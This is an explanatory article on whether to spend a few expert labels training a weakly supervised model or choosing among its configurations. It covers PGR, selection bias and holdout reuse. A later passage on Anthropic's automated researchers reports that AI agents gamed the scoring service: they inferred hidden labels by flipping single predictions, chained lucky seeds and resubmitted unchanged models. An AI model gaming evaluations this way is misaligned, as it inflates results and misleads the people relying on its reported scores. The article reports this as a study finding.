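# Using scarce expert labels to train a model or to choose among its configurations

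## What are the choices for spending a small set of expert labels?

Supervised learning fits a model to labeled examples. A small language model, a keyword rule or a crowd worker can label tens of thousands of examples for little money but will get many of them wrong. An expert makes far fewer mistakes but charges so much that a project may afford only a few hundred labels. A team with both kinds can train its model on the expert labels, or it can keep them out of training and use them to choose among models trained on the cheap labels, for instance to find the point at which training should have stopped. This choice has long come up in research on weak supervision and noisy labels. It also matters in AI safety, where people have to supervise models whose work is slow and expensive to check.

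Suppose a team wants a classifier that detects security vulnerabilities in code. The team has 50,000 snippets labeled by a small model and 200 more that security specialists have audited by hand. The specialists' labels are gold labels, meaning labels from an expert or another source that the team trusts to be correct ("expert label" means the same). The small model's labels are weak labels, which are cheap, plentiful and often wrong. Mallen and Belrose (2024) use the same task to motivate their work in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They note that reliable labels for secure and subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, especially if AI-written software looks unlike the code in which people have found vulnerabilities.

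### Weak-to-strong training

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment that most later work on this problem copies. In it, a small model supervises a large one, as a present-day stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves.

They start with a small model that has already learned from general text and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on gold labels. This model is the weak supervisor. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half, train the supervisor on one half and use its predictions on the other half as weak labels, so it never labels an example it has trained on. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task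 when the labels are correct.

The student may outperform its supervisor because of what it has already learned. A large model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably learned a good deal about what makes code unsafe. The weak labels then need only indicate which question to answer, and where they are wrong, the student may rely on its earlier learning instead. But it may also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data and naive training, the student should reproduce them perfectly and do no better than its supervisor.

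They measure the outcome with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model in the code example is right on 70% of snippets, a student trained on its labels is right on 79%, and a student trained only on gold labels is right on 88%. The first student closes 9 of the 18 points between the small model and the gold-trained student, so its PGR is 9/18, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as the student trained on gold labels.

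PGR is still in use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning older methods. Another test task, judging whether code solves a given problem, is similar to the security example.

A team with only 200 verdicts cannot compute PGR, because training a proper ceiling model takes many more gold labels. Researchers can compute it because they have plenty of gold labels and only simulate a shortage. Even if the team were given the 70% and 88% figures, a test on 200 snippets would measure the student's 79% with a standard error of about 2.9 points, or 0.16 on the PGR scale.

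Burns and colleagues also faced the code team's choice when deciding when to stop training. On their language tasks, they stopped when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. Stopping when its accuracy on gold labels peaked gave a better student, but they ruled that out as a valid method because their setup stands for tasks on which nobody has gold labels. The code team has some gold labels, so it can legitimately use them to decide when to stop, but it gives up the other uses of those labels.

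### Four uses of a gold label

The most direct use of expert labels is to fine-tune the model on them. This changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

Calibration keeps the model's weights fixed and fits a few parameters around the model. For the code classifier, gold labels can set how high the output probability must be before the system raises an alarm. The team can also use them to measure how often the small model passes insecure code as secure, and then correct for that error. For example, *StopLoss* (2026) describes monitors that watch an AI coding agent and halt runs that look bound to fail. It used 76 of one agent's successful runs to set the thresholds for that agent, aiming to halt no more than 5% of such runs by mistake, and left the monitors' own parameters unchanged.

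Retraining only a network's final layer falls between setting a threshold and fine-tuning the whole network, because it adjusts many more parameters than the first and far fewer than the second. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) reports results for a classifier of data-center hardware photographs that was first trained on model-made labels. Fine-tuning the whole classifier on human labels raised accuracy by 4.8 points, and retraining only the final layer raised it by 3.2 points.

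Selection changes no weights either. The team trains several candidates on the weak labels, scores each on the gold labels and keeps the one that scores highest. Candidates may differ in configuration, which covers everything the team sets itself, including the method, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of steps and the random seed. They may also be checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training is called early stopping, and Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) count it as part of model selection in *Weaker Than You Think*. Selection cannot return a model better than the best candidate. If the best checkpoint has a true accuracy of 81% and the gold labels lead the team to one with 79%, the selection regret is the 2-point gap between them, and more gold labels could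 recover at most those 2 points.

The last use is the final test, which measures how good the student is without changing it. The team needs this measurement before it lets the classifier approve code. In sandwiching experiments, where non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are and experts then judge the result, expert labels are used mainly for this test.

Researchers have not always counted the labels they use for selection. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that earlier work on learning from a handful of examples had used large held-out sets to choose prompts and settings. When the settings for one leading method were chosen using only the handful of examples, its performance dropped by 2 to 10% across eight tasks. Holding back a clean set remains standard practice in research on noisy labels, according to *CAVA* (2026), a study of how to value individual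 training examples. The study defends the practice by arguing that a method that trains on the held-back labels solves "a different problem", because it throws away the noisy labels that are the object of study. That is reasonable for researchers who want to understand noisy labels, but the code team wants the best classifier it can get from its 200 verdicts and 50,000 weak labels, and any label it holds back comes out of the same 200 as the labels it trains on.

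### Why a label that shaped the model cannot also test it

A test score is unbiased if it is correct on average over all the test sets the team might have drawn. This requires that the test items had no influence on the model. Fine-tuning on the test items most plainly violates this, because the model can memorise them. As a check, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained and tuned networks directly on their test items, and the networks scored between 98.9% and 100% on those items.

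When the labels are used only to choose among configurations, luck biases the winner's score upward. Suppose ten configurations of the code classifier all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 expert verdicts, each one's score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be a little over 84% on average, and the team would overstate the classifier's accuracy by about four points. Real configurations share many of their mistakes, which makes the bias smaller.

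Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested checkpoint selection on 75 training runs. They split the evaluation items in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it but by only 0.05 on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

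Repeated scoring can reveal hidden labels. Wen and colleagues kept the gold labels of their test set on a server but let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked, so "essentially our test set is a validation set". In one extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the seed with the best score and built the next generation of models on it. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The obvious remedy is to test on fresh data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not used in their search. The task changed along with the test items, so the lower coding score does not measure selection bias alone.

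Calibration usually introduces less bias because it fits so few parameters, but the bias is still there and can affect some evaluations and not others. *StopLoss* excludes every task used for calibration or early exploration when it evaluates the stopping policy, because that result depends on the threshold. It keeps the calibration runs when it evaluates whether the monitor ranks failing runs above successful ones, because the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold.

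Tuning on the test set matters less in practice than textbooks suggest, judging by the 36,000 models that Fregonara and colleagues trained on five benchmarks. It did inflate scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of network and benchmark in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. That is reassuring for comparing benchmark entries, but the code team needs the accuracy itself, and with only 200 test items, chance can affect the measured accuracy a lot. Comparing selection with training is also unfair if the selection labels double as the test set, because only the selected model was chosen using the test items. Fregonara and colleagues accept that such a comparison favours the model tuned on the test set.

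So the code team has to set some verdicts aside. If it sets aside 100, it can measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 4 points and has 100 left to improve the classifier. Most published experiments avoid this tradeoff. Mallen and Belrose count training and validation labels toward the budget, but not test labels. Zhu and colleagues likewise test on separate benchmark data, with between 500 and 23,000 gold labels. Their results therefore compare ways of improving a model without counting the labels needed to check it.

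### What the next gold label adds

The code team already has its 50,000 weak labels, so it only has to decide how to use the specialists' gold labels. Mallen and Belrose study a different choice, in which a buyer splits one budget between the two kinds and might give up one gold label for ten weak ones. For each use of the gold labels, let A(n) be the expected true accuracy of the team's final model after n of them go to that use. The next label adds A(n+1) − A(n) to that accuracy, and it should go to the use where this difference is largest. A crossover point is the n at which one use overtakes another.

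Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that judging weak labels by how far several weak sources agree, without any gold labels, can fail however much unlabeled data there is. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. A student that learns from the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one world and better in the other. A rule that sees no gold labels must get this wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The proof covers students that are linear in their labels, a class that excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Within that class, the missing information is small, and a limited number of gold labels can supply it.

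Experiments on the choice between selecting and training compare up to three arms, and readers easily run them together. Zhu and colleagues ran all three on eight English-language datasets:

- **Weak training with gold selection.** The student trains on the weak labels, and the gold labels only choose the configuration and the stopping point.
- **Gold training alone.** The model trains on the gold labels and never sees a weak one. Zhu and colleagues fixed one configuration and 6,000 steps in advance, so this arm needed no labels for selection.
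- **Weak training followed by gold training**, or sequential training. The student trains on the weak labels first and then continues on the gold ones.

The most important comparison for the code team is between gold selection and sequential training, since both use the 50,000 weak verdicts and differ in how they use the 200 gold ones. The best-known result, that training on the validation labels often beats selecting with them, comes from comparing gold selection with gold training alone. That comparison removes the weak labels as well as changing how the gold labels are used. If gold training alone wins, the case against selection is strong, because it won without the 50,000 weak labels. If it loses, training may still be the better use of the gold labels, because sequential training might have beaten both.

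Comparing training on gold labels alone with training on weak labels and then gold labels shows how much the weak labels contribute. Burns and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison, using the gold labels to train only a simple classifier on top of the frozen network. The classifier averaged 72% on the original large model and 78% on a copy first trained on weak labels, while a large model fine-tuned entirely on gold labels reached 82%. The weak labels therefore added 6 points even when gold labels were used afterward. Burns and colleagues did not vary the number of gold labels, so their results can't be used to locate a crossover point.

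"200 gold labels" can mean different things in the sequential arm. Zhu and colleagues used the same clean examples both to select the model in the weak stage and to train it in the gold stage. Mallen and Belrose kept separate training and validation sets within each stage and counted both toward the budget, so fewer than 200 of a 200-label gold budget go into training.

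## How many expert labels does it take to choose between configurations?

Suppose the code team has trained two classifiers on its 50,000 weak labels, one with a low learning rate and one with a high one, and wants to keep the better of the two. It runs both on snippets that the specialists have audited and counts how often each agrees with them. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, and the n audited snippets are a random sample of the code it will face, its score has a standard error of

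standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.8 and n = 100, this is 4 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so the team needs 400 labels to bring it down to 2 points and 1,600 to reach 1 point. The formula describes how well the team can measure one classifier on its own. Choosing between two is easier because the team only has to measure the difference between them, so 200 labels may still be useful even though two sensible learning rates may well produce classifiers only a point or two apart.

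### Comparing two candidates on the same labels

Snippets that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, do nothing to separate them. Give each snippet +1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the measured gap between the two. Write Δ for the true gap and d for the disagreement rate, the share of snippets on which the classifiers give different answers. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree, so the squared values average d. The variance for one snippet is therefore d − Δ², and over n snippets

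variance of the measured gap = (d − Δ²)/n

Suppose the classifiers disagree on 10% of snippets and the first is 5 points better. It is then the only one to be right on 7.5% of snippets, and the second is the only one to be right on 2.5%. The measured gap has the correct sign with 95% probability when the true gap is 1.645 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

n = 1.645² × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

which comes to about 105 labels. If the gap is 2 points instead of 5, the team needs about 675.

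| Disagreement rate | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 675 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 215 | 1,350 | 5,400 |
| 30% | 320 | 2,025 | 8,100 |

Scoring both candidates on the same snippets greatly reduces the number of labels needed. To choose between an 85% classifier and an 80% classifier, the team would need 105 labels if both were scored on the same snippets, but about 310 for each, or 620 in total, if they were scored on separate sets. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a study of how to score entries in machine-learning competitions, uses a paired test because rival entries tend to fail on the same items.

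They also show that good candidates can be hard to tell apart. They compared the ten leading entries in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, on 8,400 test items that had not been used to pick those ten. After correcting for nine comparisons, they found that only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader.

One way to save labels is to widen the gap between configurations, which smaller training sets may do. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) trained image classifiers on anything from a few examples per class to the full dataset. It found no pair of large architectures whose ranking clearly changed with the amount of training data, and differences were often easier to distinguish from noise on small or medium training sets. Doubling the gap at a fixed disagreement rate cuts the number of gold labels needed to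 about a quarter, and shorter training runs also use less compute. However, the paper compared architectures trained on correct labels. With weak labels, more training also gives the student more chance to learn the supervisor's mistakes, so the configuration that does best on 5,000 weak labels may not be the best on 50,000.

Early stopping is a hard case because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. If two checkpoints disagree on 3% of snippets and differ by 1 point, the team needs about 810 labels to rank them with 95% probability. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that a small validation set can mislead the stopping decision, while a large one takes examples away from training. They propose a rule that needs no validation set. It stops training once the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is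 no larger than one would expect from the chance selection of training examples.

That would help the code team against chance quirks in its 50,000 snippets, but not much against the small model's systematic errors. If the small model passes a certain kind of insecure code every time, that error recurs throughout the training data and produces a consistent gradient, which the rule would treat as worth learning. The team needs labels from another source to detect the error.

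### What a wrong choice costs

The 95% standard is stricter than the team needs. The team cares about the accuracy it ends up with, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal classifiers barely lowers that accuracy.

With 200 gold labels and a 10% disagreement rate, the team would correctly rank two candidates 2 points apart about 81% of the time. It would lose 2 points the other 19% of the time, so its expected selection regret would be 0.37 points. If the candidates were 5 points apart, the team would lose 5 points by choosing wrongly, but it would do so only about 1% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.06 points. If they were half a point apart, it would choose wrongly 41% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.2 points.

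In general, if σ is the standard error of the measured gap, then

expected regret = Δ × Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ(−x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −x. The expression is largest when the true gap is about three quarters of a standard error, and its value there is 0.17σ. For the code team σ is about 2.2 points, so its expected regret is at most 0.38 points whatever the true gap. Keeping the expected regret below half a point takes about 115 labels, far fewer than the 675 it takes to identify the better of two candidates 2 points apart.

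The same formula gives the value of additional labels. With no gold labels, a team that tosses a coin between candidates 2 points apart in accuracy loses 1 point on average. The first 100 labels cut this expected loss by 0.47 points, to 0.53, and the next 100 cut it by 0.16, to 0.37. Because the returns diminish this quickly, selection may not be the best use of the second 100 labels even if it is the best use of the first.

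Selection that works well on average can still go badly wrong with a particular validation set. The standard reference on this problem is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They trained a simple classifier on 256 artificial examples under a fine grid of settings for two hyperparameters, then used each of 100 random validation sets of 64 examples to select the settings. Selection usually worked well, but some validation sets led to models that badly underfit the data and others to models that badly overfit it. With validation sets of 256 examples, the selected settings were closer to the optimum and fewer were bad. Many still missed the exact optimum, but they lay along a "broad valley" of settings that performed about equally well.

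### Twenty candidates instead of two

Adding candidates makes the team more likely to have a good one, but also more likely to pick one that scored well by luck. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of ten equally good classifiers with independent errors looked about four points better than it was. With 20 such classifiers, the highest score on 200 gold labels is on average about 1.9 standard errors, or 5.3 points, too high. This excess, the winner's bias, grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

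The bias is smaller when the classifiers make the same mistakes. Two independent classifiers that are each 80% accurate would disagree on 32% of snippets, but two students trained on the same weak labels probably disagree on far fewer. If every pair among the 20 disagrees on 10% of snippets, the bias falls from 5.3 points to about 3.0.

In this example the regret is zero, because all the candidates are equally good. A large winner's bias makes the chosen model's score a poor estimate of its accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily mean that another candidate would have been better.

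Real candidates differ somewhat in quality, and how much they differ determines what selection is worth. Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and s the part of the noise in each score that the candidates do not share. If both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

real share = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With 200 labels and a disagreement rate of about 10%, s is about 1.6 points. If the true accuracies of the 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 62% of the winner's lead is real, and the team gains 2.9 of a possible 3.7 points over picking at random. If the standard deviation is half a point, 9% of the lead is real and the team gains less than 0.3 points. The checkpoints that Chang, Zhang and Wu examined resemble the second case, since almost none of the apparent gain remained on fresh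 items.

The team should use its gold labels to choose between candidates that are likely to differ a lot, such as different training methods, rather than between twenty random seeds of one method, which will usually differ less. If the team scores only one run of each configuration, it can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the configurations and how much from the seeds. This doesn't matter if it deploys the model it scored. If it plans to retrain with the winning settings, it has to train more runs, because more gold labels will not remove the uncertainty about seeds.

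A longer list of settings can even make the final model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version had one scale parameter for all the input features, and the flexible version had a separate one for each feature. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one, even though it could reproduce the simple version exactly and so would never do worse with perfect selection. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the simple version's error was 16.7% and the flexible version's was 22.8%, although the flexible version scored better on the criterion used to tune it. That criterion was a form of cross-validation, which rotates examples between training and validation, but Cawley and Talbot argue that the problem affects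 any criterion computed on a finite sample.

Cawley and Talbot argue that people worry too much about whether a selection criterion is unbiased and too little about its variance. A criterion that is wrong by the same amount for every candidate still picks the best one, whereas one that is right on average but very noisy may not. The 50,000 weak labels could therefore still be useful for selection, because they give very stable scores. They do harm only if their errors favour some candidates over others, as they would if one student had learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. For very small datasets, Cawley and Talbot would prefer to average over the possible settings rather than select one. The code team could do something similar by taking a vote among all 20 classifiers, which uses no gold labels but requires running 20 models.

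A team that wants a guarantee has to pay more. If it fixes K candidates before looking at the gold labels, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is, as Blum and Hardt recall, at most

2K × exp(−2ε²n)

For 20 candidates, the team needs about 1,340 labels to be 95% sure that every score is within 5 points of the truth. For 1,000 candidates, it needs about 2,120. Fifty times as many candidates require less than 60% more labels because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, K. Blum and Hardt also prove that, in the worst case, any method of estimating the best score from n labels has an error of at least order √(log K/n). The label counts above are cautious because they allow for the worst possible accuracies and ignore the benefit of scoring candidates on the same items, so 200 labels usually serve the team better than those counts suggest.

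### How much a choice reveals about the labels

Selecting among a few candidates overfits much less than training because it passes less information from the gold labels into the final model. Identifying one of K candidates takes at most log₂ K bits, so a choice among 20 classifiers passes on at most 4.3 bits, and a choice among 1,000 at most 10. The 200 gold labels can hold up to 200 bits, and a large network can memorise all of them during training.

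Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose any analysis fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of giving a misleading result. If the analyst instead chooses the analysis after seeing k bits of output computed from the data, there are at most 2ᵏ possible outputs, and so at most 2ᵏ analyses the analyst could choose. The probability of a misleading result is then at most 2ᵏ × β. With k = log₂ K, the factor 2ᵏ equals K, as in the bound for K fixed candidates.

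*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of theory, cites a related result by Russo and Zou. They bound the average bias using mutual information, which measures how much the data and the output reveal about each other. If K candidates have normally distributed scores, the winner's average bias is at most √(2 ln K) standard errors. For 20 candidates, this limit is 2.4 standard errors, not far above the actual bias of 1.9.

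The number of bits a team uses from the gold labels limits how badly it can overfit, but doesn't measure how much it gains. Selection therefore doesn't necessarily waste the labels, even though it uses 4 bits where training could use 200. If one student has learned to copy its supervisor and is right 70% of the time, and another is right 85% of the time, a single bit can improve accuracy by 15 percentage points for a team that would otherwise have kept the wrong one. Fine-tuning could use all 200 bits and do little more than memorise 200 snippets. Experiments are needed to determine which use gains more.

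The count of 4.3 bits also holds only if the team learns nothing except which candidate won, but in practice it sees all the scores. A score on 200 items can take 201 values and so reveals up to 7.7 bits, and 20 scores can reveal up to 153. This extra information matters if the team uses the scores to decide what to try next, but does no harm if it takes the winner and stops.

### Using the same labels again and again

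Most tuning proceeds in rounds. The team scores 20 classifiers, notices that low learning rates did well, trains 20 more with low learning rates, and scores those on the same 200 snippets. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. From the second round on, the candidates depend on the gold labels, so the guarantee for candidates fixed in advance no longer applies.

Dwork and colleagues simulated how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 features of pure noise and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout set too, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier.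 This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout labels only to check features one at a time, which looks like good practice, but the small biases from 10,000 checks added up to more than 13 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt describe an even simpler way to get an inflated score. Their method submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and submits their majority vote, which combines their slight advantages on the hidden labels. The resulting bias grows as √(k/n), whereas for candidates fixed in advance it grows as √(log k/n). With 200 gold labels, the best of 200 random lists would score about 60%. The majority vote would score about 71%, by a rough calculation. The true accuracy is 50% in both cases.

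In a Kaggle contest where 200 teams made nearly 1,800 valid submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the 3,600 items used to compute the public scores. They suggest this is because people who only check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best learn very little about the hidden labels. Fregonara and colleagues also measured only a small inflation in scores when they tuned on test sets.

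Their Ladder mechanism makes this habit a rule. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Even a long series of failed attempts then reveals almost nothing, and only a limited number of attempts can succeed before the score reaches its maximum. One version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. With 200 labels and 10% disagreement, the code team would switch to a new configuration only if it led by about 2.2 points, and would therefore reject many real improvements of a point or two. The team needs the margin only if it will reuse the same labels, and should just take the highest score when it compares a fixed list of candidates once.

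Parallel work requires more labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds M separate accounts, the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to M, up to logarithmic factors. Several researchers who each tune against the same gold set and then pool their results are in much the same position.

Dwork and colleagues offer a more general method, Thresholdout, through which the analyst queries the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two values are close, it returns the training-set value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation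 with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second simulation, in which 20 features did carry a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

For the code team, both methods are more useful as habits than as guarantees. With 20 submissions and 200 labels, the Ladder's proven bound allows errors of more than 50 points. The Thresholdout theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout labels to answer 100 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Looser settings worked in their simulation, but it had 10,000 holdout labels. Thresholdout saves its budget when training and holdout scores agree, but under weak supervision, a student's agreement with weak labels can differ from its accuracy on gold labels by many points. When it does, almost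 every question would use up some of the budget.

Researchers can also protect themselves by holding back whole tasks and models. Burns and colleagues report checking their students against gold labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project. In one of their main results, adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, GPT-4. Because they did not develop the method on GPT-4, repeated tuning against its scores cannot explain the gain. They took less care with a less important measure, the best accuracy a student reached at any point in training, which they warn may be slightly too high because of noise.

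### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest case of adaptive selection in weak-to-strong research is the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to propose methods, train students and share results. The weak supervisor was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. With unlimited scoring against the gold labels, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, while the human researchers reached 0.23.

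The agents made many more attempts than the humans, so their best score has the larger winner's bias. But for a fixed list of candidates, this bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. On a test set of 2,000 items, with the 18-point gap between supervisor and ceiling from the earlier code example, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good students would gain only about 0.16 in PGR, so this kind of luck is unlikely to account for the rise of 0.74.

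Adaptive search is harder to rule out because it has no such modest limit. One agent, for instance, started each generation of models from the best-scoring seed, so each round built on the luck of the last. Some agents also misused the scoring service, and Anthropic says it disqualified entries that gamed the setup. Wen and colleagues considered capping submissions, but a cap suppressed such behaviour only when it was as tight as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search.

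The better evidence comes from tasks outside the search. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to retune the hyperparameters but not to change the method. The best idea scored 0.47 on coding, which was only half its score on mathematics but about twice the best human-tuned method's score on coding. The second idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much poorer for code.

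A trial at production scale was less successful. The team applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat responses are. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, which had scored 0.78 in the original search. The agents' best idea therefore seems not to have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because it depends on the untrained model having clear preferences between two responses, and those preferences were too weak on the production data to correct many labels.

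Fresh gold labels from the original chat dataset would not have revealed this problem. They would have exposed a method that had merely been lucky on the test items, but a method that depends on a peculiarity of the dataset will do just as well on new items that share it. Even test items from a different source may not be enough. In mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that ideas exploiting patterns in the data also did well on their harder, out-of-distribution test questions. Any estimate of how many labels are needed to choose a configuration therefore holds only if the gold labels come from the task on which the team will use the model. If they come from somewhere else, a larger sample makes the results more precise but doesn't show how well the configurations will do on the team's task.

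A follow-up study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used separate data for search, final choice and testing. Agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and received scores on several benchmarks for each fault. The researchers then used a benchmark the agents never saw to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen method with simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues still caution that the agents' top search score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150. Some agents had even resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The code team could also use three separate sets, but dividing its 200 verdicts equally would leave about 67 labels in each, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 67 labels has a standard error of 4.9 points.

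## How much does selection with expert labels gain over selection with weak labels?

The code team can choose among its classifiers without gold labels by having the small model label extra snippets, at almost no cost, and keeping the classifier that agrees with those labels most often. Gold selection is worth paying for only if it finds a better classifier than this method does. It has a good chance of doing so if the team is deciding when to stop training, because a classifier's agreement with the small model that supervises it can keep rising after its accuracy has begun to fall.

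### Why accuracy peaks and then falls

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on gold labels during training. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carry over to new examples. Repeated passes over the same examples cannot explain the drop, because it came well before the student had gone through the data once. Students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was also often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If the small model is right on 70% of snippets and a student agrees with it on 85%, the student must be repeating its mistakes on at least 15% of snippets.

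Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, describe how this can happen in a simplified image task. Some images contain an easy feature, some a hard one and some both. In the code example, an easy feature might be a call to a notoriously unsafe function, and a hard one a missing length check many lines away. The supervisor can learn only the easy features, so it correctly labels images that contain both and guesses on those with only a hard feature. The student learns the hard features from the images that contain both. The size of each update depends on the remaining error, so once the student fits those images well, they hardly affect its weights. The wrongly labeled images still produce large updates, which begin to undo what the student has learned. Oh and colleagues observed this decline in experiments but did not prove that it must occur.

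*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives a formula for the student's error throughout training in a simpler kind of network. The formula splits the error into a bias, which reflects what the student has not yet learned, and a variance, which reflects the supervisor's quirks. The bias falls during training and the variance rises, so the best stopping point is partway through. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

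At the best stopping point, the student's error can be as small as roughly the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.1, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's could be around 0.01 but never lower. But the best stopping point depends on how complex the true pattern is, which the team does not know. If the pattern has simple and complex parts, those parts may need different stopping points.

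### What gold stopping gained

Burns and colleagues measured what a team would gain by stopping at the true peak, both on their language tasks and on reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two chat replies people prefer.

| Task and training method | Gold stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, plain training | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, plain training | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
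| Reward modeling, plain training | End of training | about 5 points |
| Language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, plain training | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| The same tasks, with the confidence term | Stopping on weak labels | about 5 points |

Using weak labels to choose when to stop training captured only about a third of the available gain on the language tasks. In the code example, a student trained on gold labels is 18 points more accurate than the small model, so a 10-point gain in performance gap recovered (PGR) equals 1.8 points of accuracy.

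The code team should expect less than this, because Burns and colleagues found the peak using the test labels themselves. Suppose the team has to choose between the checkpoint that scores best on the weak labels and an earlier one that is 1.8 points better. If the two disagree on 10% of snippets, the team would pick the better one about 79% of the time using 200 gold labels, for an average gain of about 1.4 points. Choosing among many neighbouring checkpoints would be harder.

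The gain also depends heavily on the training method. The confidence term rewards the student for confidence in its own answers and uses no gold labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, it reduced the advantage of gold stopping by about two thirds, mainly by making students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

Other training methods may have a similar effect. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, 2025) found that strong language models also overfit weak labels in mathematics. Filtering out wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so they improved the labels and the questions together. Some of their models reached a PGR of 100%. A student that copies few mistakes gains less from a well-chosen stopping point, so the team should try such methods before using gold labels to choose when to stop.

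### When weak labels rank candidates correctly

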